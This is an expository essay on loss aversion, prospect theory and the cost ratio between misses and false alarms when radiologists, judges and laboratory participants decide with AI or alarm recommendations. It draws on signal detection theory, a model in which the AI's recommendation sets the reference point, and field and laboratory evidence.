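# Loss Aversion and the Cost of a Missed Finding in Decisions Made with AI

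## Misses, false alarms and loss aversion: the basic quantities

Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size. Psychologists and economists have studied it mainly with bets over modest sums of money. It is also relevant to work in which one kind of mistake is much worse than another, and people now use the output of AI systems to make decisions in much of that work. Radiology is the usual example. A radiologist looks at a scan along with the output of a classifier, a program that either flags the scan ("something is there") or gives an all-clear ("nothing is there"). The radiologist then decides whether to recall the patient for further tests.

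The decision can go wrong in two ways. A miss, or false negative, means saying "no tumour" when there is one. A false alarm, or false positive, means saying "tumour" when there is none. A missed tumour can kill the patient, while a false alarm usually means another test and an anxious wait.

Reliance on the AI means letting its output settle the decision, and overreliance means following it when it is wrong. We need to treat flags and all-clears separately, because following a wrong flag produces a false alarm and following a wrong all-clear produces a miss. A radiologist may be right to trust one output and double-check the other, depending on how common the disease is, how good the AI is, and how serious the consequences of each error are.

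### The action threshold

Let p be the probability that this patient has the disease, given everything the radiologist knows, including the AI's output. Let c_miss be the cost of a miss and c_FA the cost of a false alarm, each counted as the extra harm compared with making the right decision about the same patient. Recalling the patient is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its average cost is (1 − p) · c_FA. Sending the patient home is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its average cost is p · c_miss. Recall is the cheaper choice when

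(1 − p) · c_FA < p · c_miss,

and solving for p gives the action threshold, the probability of disease above which acting costs less on average than not acting:

p* = c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss).

The threshold p* depends only on the cost ratio, c_miss divided by c_FA. If the two errors have equal costs, the ratio is 1 and p* is 0.5, which means recalling a patient when disease is more likely than not. At a ratio of 10, the threshold falls to 1/11, or 0.091. At a ratio of 99, it is 0.01, which means accepting up to 99 false alarms for each tumour caught.

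The formula can also be used to infer a doctor's cost ratio from the probability at which the doctor starts to act. Herzog (2016) did this in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, using published data on 28 emergency physicians triaging trauma patients. The ratios for the middle 90% of physicians ranged from 16 to 45, which correspond to thresholds of about 5.9% and 2.2%. Herzog calls this the "benefits–harms ratio", meaning the benefit of catching a case relative to the harm of a false alarm. If a patient had a 4% chance of serious injury, a doctor with a ratio of 45 would act and a doctor with a ratio of 16 would not, even if both agreed on the 4%. Researchers have since inferred cost ratios from radiologists' decisions too.

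Herzog's method comes from signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well an observer can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence the observer demands before reporting a signal. Hanover College's teaching page *Costs and Benefits in SDT* states the usual assumption that people set the amount of evidence they demand so that benefits outweigh costs, but adds that they could also set it at random. Herzog likewise thinks many decision makers don't know what ratio their decisions imply.

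### The same AI at four cost ratios

Suppose that the disease is present in 5% of cases (the prevalence), and that the AI flags 90% of the scans that show a tumour (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of those that don't (its specificity). Suppose also that the radiologist has no other information. In practice radiologists can read the scans themselves, but leaving that out isolates the effect of the AI's output.

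Out of 1,000 patients, 50 have a tumour. The AI flags 45 of them and clears 5. Of the 950 healthy patients, it flags 95 and clears 855. That makes 140 flags, of which 45 are correct, and 860 all-clears, of which 855 are correct. Predictive value is the share of outputs of each kind that are correct, so it is 32% for flags and 99.4% for all-clears. A cleared patient still has a 0.6% chance of having a tumour. The AI classifies 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy patients correctly, but about two in three flags are wrong because healthy patients far outnumber ill ones.

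At a cost ratio of 1, the threshold is 50%. The probability after a flag is only 32%, so the radiologist should ignore the flag. Sending everybody home would produce 50 errors in 1,000 cases, while following the AI would produce 100. At a ratio of 10, the threshold is 9.1%, which lies between the probabilities after an all-clear and after a flag, so the radiologist should follow the AI in both cases. At a ratio of 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, which is lower than the risk that remains after an all-clear, so the radiologist should recall the patient whatever the AI's output.

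The table gives the total cost per 1,000 patients of three simple policies, with one false alarm as the unit.

| Cost ratio | Action threshold | Recall nobody | Follow the AI | Recall everybody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 950 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 500 | 145 | 950 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 4,950 | 590 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 50,000 | 5,095 | 950 |

Following the AI is best when a miss is between about 2.1 times (95 false flags against 45 true ones) and 171 times (855 correct all-clears against 5 wrong ones) as bad as a false alarm. Below that range it is better to overrule every flag, and above it to overrule every all-clear. Neither choice requires bias or misplaced distrust. A radiologist who considers a miss 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and so overrules every all-clear, may still think highly of the AI.

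Counting cases of overreliance can mislead in the same way. At a ratio of 10, a radiologist using the best available policy follows the AI when it is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. These all count as overreliance by definition, yet any other policy based on the AI's output alone would lead to a greater total loss.

### Prospect theory

So far the radiologist has simply added up costs, but people don't quite do this. The best-known account of what they do instead is prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised the theory and supplied formulas and numbers that researchers still use.

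In the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, rather than by the total they end up with. Losses count for more than equal gains, by a factor λ (lambda). Sensitivity also diminishes with distance from the reference point, so that the step from losing $100 to losing $110 matters less than the step from losing nothing to losing $10. The 1992 value function puts these together:

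v(x) = x^α for a gain (x ≥ 0)

v(x) = −λ · (−x)^β for a loss (x < 0)

To estimate the parameters, Tversky and Kahneman had 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford choose between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for both α and β and 2.25 for λ. In the raw answers, the students required a median possible gain of $101 to accept a coin flip that could lose them $50, and $202 to accept one that could lose them $100.

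Probability weighting is the remaining part of the theory. People act as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. For losses the 1992 formula is

w(p) = p^δ / (p^δ + (1 − p)^δ)^(1/δ),

with a median δ of 0.69. Gains have the same formula with a parameter of 0.61. Put numbers in and a 5% risk of a loss weighs about as much as 11% would, while a 50% risk weighs about as much as 45%.

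A 1% risk is weighted as if it were about 4%. That figure deserves less trust, because Tversky and Kahneman claim a good fit only between 5% and 95%, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Their own data are inconsistent in this range. The median student would pay $3 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $200, which is one and a half times the expected loss, but $14 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $400, which is three and a half times the expected loss. The 0.6% risk that remains after an all-clear also falls in this range, where the weighting is poorly known.

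What does all this do to the action threshold? Take λ first. If the radiologist counts both errors as losses, λ multiplies both costs, and

p* = λ · c_FA / (λ · c_FA + λ · c_miss),

which is the old threshold again. A radiologist who hates losses then behaves exactly like one who doesn't. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion*, state the general point: λ cancels whenever every possible outcome is a loss, so researchers can only measure it with gambles that mix losses and gains.

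λ matters when the two errors fall on different sides of the reference point. Say the radiologist regards recall as the normal course of events. Sending a healthy patient home then feels like a gain, namely a test saved, and sending an ill patient home feels like a loss. Only the miss gets multiplied:

p* = c_FA / (c_FA + λ · c_miss).

With a cost ratio of 10 and a λ of 2, the threshold drops from 0.091 to 1/21, or 0.048, if the radiologist sees a miss as the loss. But if the radiologist's reference point is sending people home, the unnecessary recall is the loss and the tumour found is the gain, and the threshold rises to 2/12, or 0.167. Loss aversion can therefore lower or raise the threshold, so a prediction about misses must specify the reference point. One proposal is that the AI's recommendation sets it.

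Diminishing sensitivity raises the threshold, because it shrinks large losses more than small ones. With an exponent of 0.88, a loss ten times as large weighs only 7.6 times as much, and p* goes up from 0.091 to 0.116. Probability weighting works against this, since it inflates the small chance of a tumour. When both errors are losses, the two effects combine neatly and give

p* / (1 − p*) = (cost ratio)^(−β/δ).

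At a ratio of 10 and with the 1992 medians, p* is 0.050. This is almost the same threshold that a λ of 2 gave in the earlier case, but this calculation doesn't use λ. So if a radiologist starts recalling patients at 5% when the costs imply a threshold of 9%, either loss aversion or overweighting of small probabilities could explain it, and we can't tell which from the threshold alone.

### How solid is loss aversion?

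The figure of 2.25 comes from 25 students, a small sample for a number that has been used for so long. The students received a flat $25 whatever they chose. Tversky and Kahneman defended the flat fee by saying that paying people according to their choices had made little difference in similar experiments.

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) provides the best aggregate evidence. It collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean λ of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102. The 2021 working paper gives more detail. The estimates are skewed, with a median of 1.69, and about 94% of them exceed 1. Unpublished papers gave values about 0.27 lower than published ones, a difference that was not statistically significant but is consistent with some selective publication. Observable features of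 the studies explained only 14.4% of the variation between estimates. Of 185 studies, 154 used monetary rewards and 2 used health, so applying a λ of 2 to a missed tumour is a large extrapolation.

Other meta-analyses have produced lower estimates of λ. Brown and colleagues discuss two. One, on consumer brand choice, found a λ between 1.49 and 1.73, depending on the model. In the other, Lukasz Walasek and colleagues fitted the same model to the raw data from 17 articles and got 1.31.

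Some critics doubt that loss aversion is a general effect. Gal and Rucker (2017), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that losses do not, on balance, have more impact than gains. Critics have proposed other explanations, including status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are. Someone who refuses a bet avoids a possible loss but also leaves things as they are, and the usual experiments can't show which of these motivated the refusal.

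In *Moderating Loss Aversion*, Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues (2020) used five samples totalling 17,720 people, including over 3,000 millionaires, to answer the complaint that loss aversion is an artefact of testing students, for whom the sums are large. In one study, they offered 360 European car buyers coin flips with a possible gain of €6 and a possible loss of between €2 and €7. They found loss aversion at every level of knowledge and experience, but it was weaker among people who knew the domain well. For example, car buyers who knew more about fuel economy were less loss averse about fuel economy but no less so about comfort. If that carries over to medicine, experienced radiologists should be less loss averse about scans than the average experimental participant. It might not, because Mrkva and colleagues also cite work in which experienced trading card dealers showed less loss aversion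 than novices, and other work in which experienced options traders showed more.

Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, then criticised the design of the coin-flip series itself. When the gain is fixed and most of the losses on the list are smaller than the gain, a careless participant looks loss averse. In one of the lists that Mrkva and colleagues used, the gain was $100 and the losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100, and Zeif and Yechiam calculate that a person answering at random would have an average λ of 3.47. They first replicated the original result, with a λ of 1.59 for the small bets. Putting the same bets in random order reduced this to 1.32. When they also centred the losses on the gain, the effect disappeared, with 50.7% of participants accepting an even bet of $6 and a mean λ of 0.92. With real money at stake, 68.5% accepted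 that bet.

Across their studies, Zeif and Yechiam found no loss aversion for amounts up to $20, but a mean λ of 1.16 around $40 and about 1.54 around $100. This is a problem for the original theory, in which λ is a constant, but it does little to refute loss aversion for serious losses, such as a missed cancer. These experiments can't show whether λ keeps rising beyond $100, or whether it means the same thing when the loss falls on a patient.

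λ also varies between people. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) classed about half of the US population as loss tolerant, meaning that they put more weight on gains than on losses and would accept gambles that lose money on average. The estimate comes from three representative surveys with real payments and 3,000 participants in total. Experts had expected 70% to 90% of people to be loss averse. The result conflicts with the meta-analysis, where samples from the general public gave somewhat higher values of λ than students did. Skewed averages can't fully explain the conflict, because the individual medians in the meta-analysis also average about 1.8.

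The dispute over the size of λ affects the action threshold less than the cost ratio does. With a cost ratio of 10 and only the miss counted as a loss, p* is 0.091 with no loss aversion, 0.071 with Walasek's 1.31, 0.049 with the mean of 1.955 and 0.043 with the original 2.25. Raising the cost ratio to 99 with no loss aversion lowers p* to 0.01, well below all of these values. In the example with 5% prevalence, a λ of 2 does not change the radiologist's decisions at a ratio of 10, since 32% and 0.6% still lie on opposite sides of the threshold. It would lead the radiologist to wrongly overrule an all-clear only at ratios between about 86 and 171.

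### Risk aversion, regret and justified caution

Risk aversion is a dislike of uncertainty in the outcome, such as preferring a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. It needs no reference point and applies even when nobody can lose anything. Standard economics derives it from the diminishing value of extra wealth. That effect should hardly matter over a few dollars, which is why researchers have cared so much about small bets. Risk aversion and loss aversion can even point in opposite directions. The students who demanded $202 against a possible loss of $100 were mostly risk seeking when the probability of a loss was 50% or more. In 87% of those choices, they preferred the gamble to a sure loss equal to the gamble's average loss. Chapman and colleagues also found that their measure of attitudes to gains and losses predicted behaviour outside the survey, such as gambling and holding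 stocks, better than measures of risk aversion did.

In the regret theory of the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, people instead compare what they got with what the rejected option would have given them in the same circumstances. Tversky and Kahneman tested an implication of this theory on 156 money managers, using hypothetical bets on the next day's movement of the Dow Jones index. In one problem, both bets paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points. In the other, both paid nothing in that event, and everything else stayed the same. Because the two options always paid the same amount in that event, neither choice could lead to regret if it happened, so regret theory implies that nobody should change preference between the problems. Yet 53% of the managers chose the sure $25,000 in the first problem and the riskier bet in the second.

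That counts against regret as a full theory of choice, though doctors may still feel it. Regret could have a separate effect when they work with AI. A radiologist who misses a tumour after overruling a flag knows that accepting the flag would have caught it. Without an AI, the same miss would harm the patient just as much, but there would be no record of a rejected recommendation.

A justified high cost ratio is the hardest of these to tell from loss aversion, because the two can produce identical decisions. If only the miss counts as a loss, a radiologist with a λ of 2 and a cost ratio of 50 has the same threshold as one with no loss aversion and a cost ratio of 100. Herzog's range of 16 to 45 among emergency physicians could reflect different views about patients' interests, different degrees of loss aversion, or both. Calling a doctor's caution a bias therefore requires either an independent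 estimate of the errors' costs or an experiment that changes the reference point while keeping those costs fixed.

### Stakes, cost ratio and loss framing

Experimenters who want to reproduce the seriousness of medical decisions in the laboratory can change three things. Suppose participants look for tumours in images and earn $10 for each tumour they catch and $1 for each healthy image they clear. A miss then costs them $10, a false alarm costs them $1, and p* is 0.091.

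Raising the stakes means increasing both costs in proportion, say to $100 for one error and $10 for the other. The cost ratio is still 10, so the threshold doesn't move. It doesn't move under the 1992 value function either, because multiplying every outcome by the same amount doesn't change preferences. Higher stakes might make participants try harder. They might also raise λ, if Zeif and Yechiam are right that it grows with the sums involved, but that would shift the threshold only for people who see one error as a loss and the other as a missed gain.

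Raising the cost ratio makes one error worse relative to the other. If participants earn $99 for catching a tumour and still earn $1 for clearing a healthy image, the threshold falls to 0.01, and they should accept many more false alarms, whatever their attitude to losses.

Loss framing describes the same pay as money taken away for errors instead of money earned for correct answers. The experimenter hands over the full amount in advance, then deducts $10 for each miss and $1 for each false alarm. Participants' final pay is the same under either description. If they accept the new reference point, both errors become losses, λ cancels, and the threshold remains at 0.091. If the experimenter instead deducts $1 for each error of either kind, this is still loss framing, but the cost ratio is 1, and participants who want to keep their money should report a tumour only when they think it more likely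 than not.

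## A model in which the AI's recommendation sets the reference point

The effect of loss aversion on the action threshold depends on the reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) propose in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* that the AI's recommendation sets this reference point.

Their model is a game between the designer of an AI and the person who uses it. The designer first chooses a rule that turns the AI's information into one of two recommendations. A case then arrives, and the AI and the user each have some information about it that the other lacks. The user sees the recommendation, combines it with what else they know, and acts. Finally, the truth comes out, and both players suffer a loss if the user's action was wrong.

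The paper's running example is a judge who either jails a defendant, the "safe" action, or releases them, the "risky" one. In radiology, the safe action is to recall the patient and the risky one is to clear them, so a safe recommendation is a flag and a risky one is an all-clear. The designer cares only about the real costs, c_FA and c_miss, but the radiologist feels an extra cost, Δ, when an error also contradicts the AI.

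| Error | Real cost | Felt cost after a flag | Felt cost after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a healthy patient | c_FA | c_FA | c_FA + Δ_FA |
| Clearing an ill patient | c_miss | c_miss + Δ_miss | c_miss |

After a flag, clearing the patient has an average felt cost of p · (c_miss + Δ_miss), against (1 − p) · c_FA for a recall. After an all-clear, clearing costs p · c_miss and a recall costs (1 − p) · (c_FA + Δ_FA). Each output now has its own threshold:

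after a flag, p* = c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss + Δ_miss)

after an all-clear, p* = (c_FA + Δ_FA) / (c_FA + Δ_FA + c_miss).

Nothing so far requires loss aversion, since Δ could just as well be the unpleasantness of an audit. Prospect theory gives it a size. The radiologist compares each result with what following the AI would have led to for the same patient. After a flag, only a miss counts as a loss, so Δ_miss is (λ − 1) · c_miss. After an all-clear, only a needless recall does, so Δ_FA is (λ − 1) · c_FA. Substituting these gives

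after a flag, p* = c_FA / (c_FA + λ · c_miss)

after an all-clear, p* = λ · c_FA / (λ · c_FA + c_miss).

With a cost ratio of 10 and a λ of 2, the threshold is 0.091 without the effect, 0.048 after a flag and 0.167 after an all-clear. The last two figures are the same as those given earlier for radiologists with different fixed reference points. Here, a single radiologist's threshold switches between them from scan to scan, depending on the AI's recommendation.

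Suppose a patient has a 10% probability of cancer, given all the evidence, including the AI's output. Clearing 1,000 such patients would miss 100 cancers, which is as bad as 1,000 false alarms. Recalling them would cause 900 false alarms, so recall is the better choice, and the radiologist chooses it if the AI flagged them. If the AI gave an all-clear, each needless recall feels like two, so recalling them seems as bad as 1,800 false alarms, and the radiologist sends them home. Loss aversion can therefore cause misses as well as prevent them. Any λ above 1.11 is enough to cause the wrong decision here, so even Walasek's low estimate of 1.31 would do it. For a patient at 15%, λ would have to be above 1.76.

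A λ of 2 doubles the strength of evidence the radiologist needs to contradict the AI in either direction. In the earlier example with 5% prevalence, an all-clear leaves 5 ill patients for every 855 healthy ones. If the radiologist's errors are independent of the AI's, the radiologist's own reading must raise the odds of cancer 17-fold to justify a recall, or 34-fold with a λ of 2. To justify overruling a flag, the reading must cut the odds by a factor of 4.7, or 9.5 with a λ of 2.

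### How much harm it does

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that larger extra costs make people follow the AI more and never improve their decisions. A radiologist who is certain about a scan has no error to fear and ignores a conflicting recommendation, so the harm occurs only in uncertain cases. If the extra costs are very large and the AI has much less information than the radiologist, the radiologist can make worse decisions with the AI's advice than without it. That can't happen without the extra costs, because someone who interprets advice correctly can always disregard it.

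One of their examples shows roughly how large the problem is. The radiologist and the AI each see a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the patient is ill if the two numbers add up to at least 1. Half the patients are then ill, far more than in screening, but the arithmetic is simple. The table gives the cost per 1,000 patients in this example at a cost ratio of 10, with one false alarm as the unit. The last row shows one of the remedies discussed later.

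| Advice from the AI | No loss aversion | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 455 | 455 |
| Flag or all-clear | 227 | 238 |
| Flag, all-clear or "don't know" | 152 | 156 |

With two outputs, loss aversion wastes about 5% of what the AI saves. The proof that advice can backfire is correct, but backfiring requires far more extreme conditions than these.

The proof also assumes that the designer and the radiologist agree about the real costs. If the right ratio is 10 but an anxious radiologist uses 20, a λ of 2 puts the threshold after an all-clear at 2/22, or 0.091, which is the correct value. Loss aversion would then correct the radiologist's overcaution on cleared scans but worsen it on flagged ones.

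### Three remedies and their price

If overruling one recommendation carries a larger penalty than overruling the other, the simplest remedy is for the AI to give that recommendation less often. McLaughlin and Spiess focus on the flag because overruling it risks a miss, which is worse than a false alarm, and the extra penalty grows with the severity of the error. In the example, if radiologists feel an extra penalty only when they overrule flags, the AI should flag 49.4% of patients instead of 50%. But loss aversion applies to both recommendations, and when the calculation includes both penalties, the AI should flag more patients, 51.1%. The penalty for overruling an all-clear is smaller, but it shifts the radiologists' threshold further (up by 0.076, compared with down by 0.043 after a flag) and makes more decisions worse. Either adjustment removes only about 1% of the harm, and only if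 radiologists know that the AI's cutoff has moved and interpret its recommendations accordingly.

The second remedy is a "don't know" output for cases in which the AI's information is inconclusive. This lowers the cost in the example from 238 to 156. Without any loss aversion, the cost would still fall from 227 to 152, so most of the improvement comes from having three labels instead of two. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that an AI with this option can always do at least as well as the better of the person alone and the AI alone. However, the radiologist loses guidance on the intermediate cases. The remedy also depends on "don't know" being neutral, and a cautious radiologist might well treat it as a reason to recall.

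Many systems show a probability instead of a label. A radiologist with a cost ratio of 10 may read any score above 9.1% as a flag, and the designer can't remove the implied recommendation without removing the score. The third remedy is to withhold scores in a band around the threshold. This removes information, so a radiologist with no loss aversion would only make worse decisions. The hidden scores also belong to the borderline patients, for whom the difference between 5% and 15% could change the decision. McLaughlin and Spiess show a net gain from withholding scores in a narrow band, in an example with a cost ratio of 1.

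### Is the recommendation really the reference point?

The model assumes that the AI's recommendation sets the reference point. McLaughlin and Spiess defend this assumption partly by arguing that institutions examine an error more closely when the person who made it ignored advice. They also cite experiments in which people followed advice more closely if they saw it before forming a judgement than if they saw it afterwards. That result would fit the assumption, but it would also fit anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees.

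A radiologist might instead compare every result with the patient being healthy. Let d be the harm that the disease does even when the radiologist catches it. The average felt cost is (1 − p) · λ · c_FA + p · λ · d for a recall and p · λ · (d + c_miss) for clearing the patient. Both λ and d drop out of the comparison, which leaves the ordinary threshold of 0.091 after either AI output. An all-clear would still reduce recalls, but only because it is evidence that the patient is healthy. The radiologist would recall the patient at 10% whatever the AI's label.

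The model also leaves out two parts of prospect theory, diminishing sensitivity and probability weighting. Adding both, with the 1992 medians and a λ of 2, lowers the threshold after an all-clear from 16.7% to about 11.5%. The patient at 10% still goes home, but is now close to the threshold. After a flag, the threshold drops below 2%, where the weighting formula is unreliable. A designer who trusted the formula could try to offset the weighting by adjusting the displayed scores, but a 10% risk of a loss would have to appear as about 4%, which would mislead anyone who read it as the actual risk.

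Radiologists may also follow the AI because departing from it is inconvenient. McLaughlin and Spiess consider a fixed cost for any departure from the recommendation, right or wrong, such as having to write a justification. If this cost equals that of one false alarm and the cost ratio is 10, the threshold after an all-clear is 18%, close to what a λ of 2 produces. After a flag, the threshold is zero, so the radiologist recalls flagged patients even when they are almost certainly healthy. Loss aversion doesn't lower the threshold to zero at any finite λ, because someone who is nearly sure of being right expects almost no loss.

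### Evidence from the courts

Bail hearings provide good field evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 cases in Kentucky from March 2011 to June 2013. Throughout that period, officials used the same points checklist to class each defendant's risk of rearrest or failure to appear in court as low, moderate or high. In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges not demand money bail from low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, but it made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could overrule the recommendation by giving a few words of explanation over the phone.

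The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points relative to the high-risk group, from a base of 31%. Part of this rise may have come from judges who only began looking at the risk levels when the law required it. After accounting for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in cases near the cutoff.

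A lenient recommendation corresponds to an all-clear, and releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime corresponds to a miss. The change is in the direction the model predicts, but Albright attributes it to blame, since a judge who followed the recommendation can share responsibility for a bad outcome with whoever designed it. In that account the all-clear lowers the cost of a miss, whereas in the loss-aversion account it raises the cost of a false alarm. We can't tell the two apart from the threshold, because halving the cost of a miss gives c_FA / (c_FA + c_miss/2), which at a ratio of 10 is 0.167, the same as with a λ of 2. Judges may also have deferred to the recommendation because it came from the legislature, which has an authority that a hospital's classifier doesn't.

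*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* provides some evidence about flags too. Judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and rates of misconduct changed little. Blame seems a better explanation than loss aversion, because judges' fear of voters plausibly rises and falls with the electoral calendar, and there is no obvious reason for their λ to do so.

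Whether following the advice more closely does harm depends on how good people are at overruling it. The model assumes that they use their own information correctly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. Most overrides by those 90% were no better than random. A stronger pull towards the recommendation would probably have improved most of these judges' decisions.

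### Evidence from the laboratory

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2021) ran a laboratory experiment on algorithmic risk scores. As McLaughlin and Spiess summarise it, the scores could make people give too much weight to perceived risk and too little to other things that mattered to the decision. If seeing a score makes a radiologist care more about cancer in general, the effective cost ratio rises and the threshold falls after both outputs, whereas in the model, a reference point at the recommendation raises the threshold after an all-clear.

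*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024; revised November 2026) reports an online experiment that tested some of the paper's ideas about design. In it, 1,083 people each made 25 hiring decisions about imaginary applicants. Participants could see the job but not the applicant's personality type, while the algorithm had the personality type but not the job. All the engineers were good hires, so participants needed no help with them. One group got no advice, and the others each got one of four versions of the algorithm's advice.

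| Advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| None | 69.5% |
| The algorithm's best guess about all applicants | 76.2% |
| The same, but silent on two of the five personality types | 78.8% |
| Best guess about non-engineers only | 81.6% |
| The same, but silent on two of the five personality types | 80.1% |

The best version differed from the ordinary best guess for only one personality type. It did better because it concentrated on the applicants participants found hard to judge. This suggests tuning a medical classifier to the scans radiologists find difficult. Withholding some recommendations improved the ordinary version but made no statistically detectable difference to the best version.

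None of this tests loss aversion. Participants earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct, so hiring a bad applicant and rejecting a good one cost them the same. The versions also conveyed different information. To test the reference point, an experimenter could tell participants that the final probability of a tumour is 10%, make a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm, and vary only the AI's label. Keeping the decisions anonymous would reduce the role of blame. If the recommendation is the reference point, participants with a λ of 2 should recall the patient after a flag and clear the same patient after an all-clear. If the patient's health is the reference point, they should recall the patient both times.

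## Laboratory alarms: re-checking the all-clear and paying for warnings

Psychologists who study alarms have run experiments that come close to this test. Like a classifier, an alarm system either raises a flag or gives an all-clear, which may be silence or a green light. Researchers call following a flag "compliance" and following an all-clear "reliance", and they measure the two separately. In many of their experiments, participants who doubt the output can also spend time or points to check it, and whether they check flags or all-clears shows which error they worry about.

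### When people check an alarm

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments in which 256 participants supervised a simulated chemical plant. An automatic inspector showed a red light for containers it classified as faulty and a green light for the rest. It flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The experimenters varied the share of flags that were correct from 10% to 90% by changing how common faults were. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the cost ratio was 1 and the action threshold was 50%.

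In the first experiment, participants could only act on a flag or ignore it. When 10% of flags were correct, they ended up acting on about 16% of all flags. When 70% or 90% were correct, they acted on nearly all. These rates were close to those that would have earned them the most.

In the second experiment, participants could also look up a container's true state, which took about eight seconds away from another paid task. They mostly acted without checking when 90% of flags were correct, but checked almost every flag when 10% were correct. The risk of error without a check was the same 10%, whether they acted on a flag in the first case or ignored one in the second. A check was also worth the same in both cases, 0.4 points on average, because one time in ten it turned a loss of two points into a gain of two. Checking left less time for the other task. When half or fewer of the flags were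 correct, participants completed an average of 60.5 orders in that task, compared with 74.7 in the first experiment. Almost doubling the length of a check made little difference in the third experiment.

One explanation is that participants feared misses more than false alarms, since ignoring a flag risks a miss and acting on one risks a false alarm. But ignoring a flag also means contradicting the system. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a λ of 2 makes a 10% risk of wrongly ignoring a flag feel like a 20% risk, so people would check more even if they considered the two errors equally bad.

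The green lights help to separate these explanations, because a participant who accepts an all-clear can miss a fault without contradicting anything. Participants checked significantly more green lights when 93% of them were correct than when 98% were. Apparently a small risk of a miss was enough to make them check, which points to a fear of misses. But faults were also more common in the 93% condition, which may explain some of the difference.

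*Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems* (Günzler and Manzey, 2013) tested whether the fear depends on how dangerous the task seems, using a low-risk monitoring task and a neutrally named "assistant system". Participants whose cues were 10% correct put a lot of effort into checking them, while those whose cues were 90% correct didn't. This pattern almost exactly matched that of an earlier experiment with a riskier task and an "alarm system". Günzler and Manzey concluded that people have a general bias towards acting on a cue, whatever the perceived risk. However, they were comparing two separate studies, and an experiment that varied the description within one study found something different.

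### Cancer screening or tissue sorting

Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students blurred images of nine digits for one second each. Half the images contained a 3, and the students had to say whether it was there. They earned 10 points for a right answer and lost 10 for a wrong one. For 2 points, they could see the image again for three seconds.

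Each student worked with one of three imperfect aids. The counts in the table follow from the aids' predictive values and the fact that half the images contained a target.

| Aid | Correct flags | Correct all-clears | False alarms per 80 images | Misses per 80 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 80% | 80% | 8 | 8 |
| False-alarm-prone | 60% | 80% | 24 | 4 |
| Miss-prone | 80% | 60% | 4 | 24 |

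Some students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which showed red and green signals labelled "target" and "no target". The others were told they were sorting two kinds of tissue with a decision aid, which showed dark blue and light blue signals labelled "tissue A" and "tissue B". Both groups had the same images and pay scheme. A right answer was worth 20 points more than a wrong one, and a re-check cost 2 points. For both groups, a re-check was therefore worthwhile after either signal if it raised the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points.

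Students re-checked more often under the cancer description, and they re-checked all-clears more often than flags. The cancer description also increased re-checking more for all-clears than for flags. With the neutral aid, students re-checked all-clears more often even though both outputs were right 80% of the time. Reluctance to contradict the aid can't explain this, because accepting either output means following the aid. The students seem to have treated a miss as worse than their pay made it.

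But the students did so under the tissue description too. Wiczorek and Meyer attribute this to their images. "Tissue A" and "tissue B" sound equivalent, but only one kind of image contained a 3, so the students sorting tissue were still searching for a target and could still worry about missing it.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't involve worry, is that a second look is more useful after an all-clear, even when both errors carry the same penalty. Someone who spots a 3 within a second knows it is there, but someone who doesn't may not have looked at all nine digits. This could explain why people re-check all-clears more often in general, but not why the gap is larger under the cancer description.

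That larger gap is therefore the most informative result, but it is modest. The description accounted for about 6% of the relevant variation in re-checking, and each combination of aid and description had about 12 students. The description made a difference only with the false-alarm-prone aid, where re-checking was highest under "cancer" and lowest under "tissue". Wiczorek and Meyer had expected an effect with all three aids. They also changed several things at once, so the red light or the word "alarm" may have mattered as much as the word "cancer".

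The special role of the false-alarm-prone aid fits earlier research, which Wiczorek and Meyer summarise. In several experiments, an aid's false alarms made people less willing to follow both its flags and its all-clears, while its misses reduced only their willingness to follow its all-clears. Some researchers think that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Others think that people are afraid of missing something, so any kind of error makes them less willing to follow an all-clear. Wiczorek and Meyer lean towards the second explanation but say their experiment can't show which is correct.

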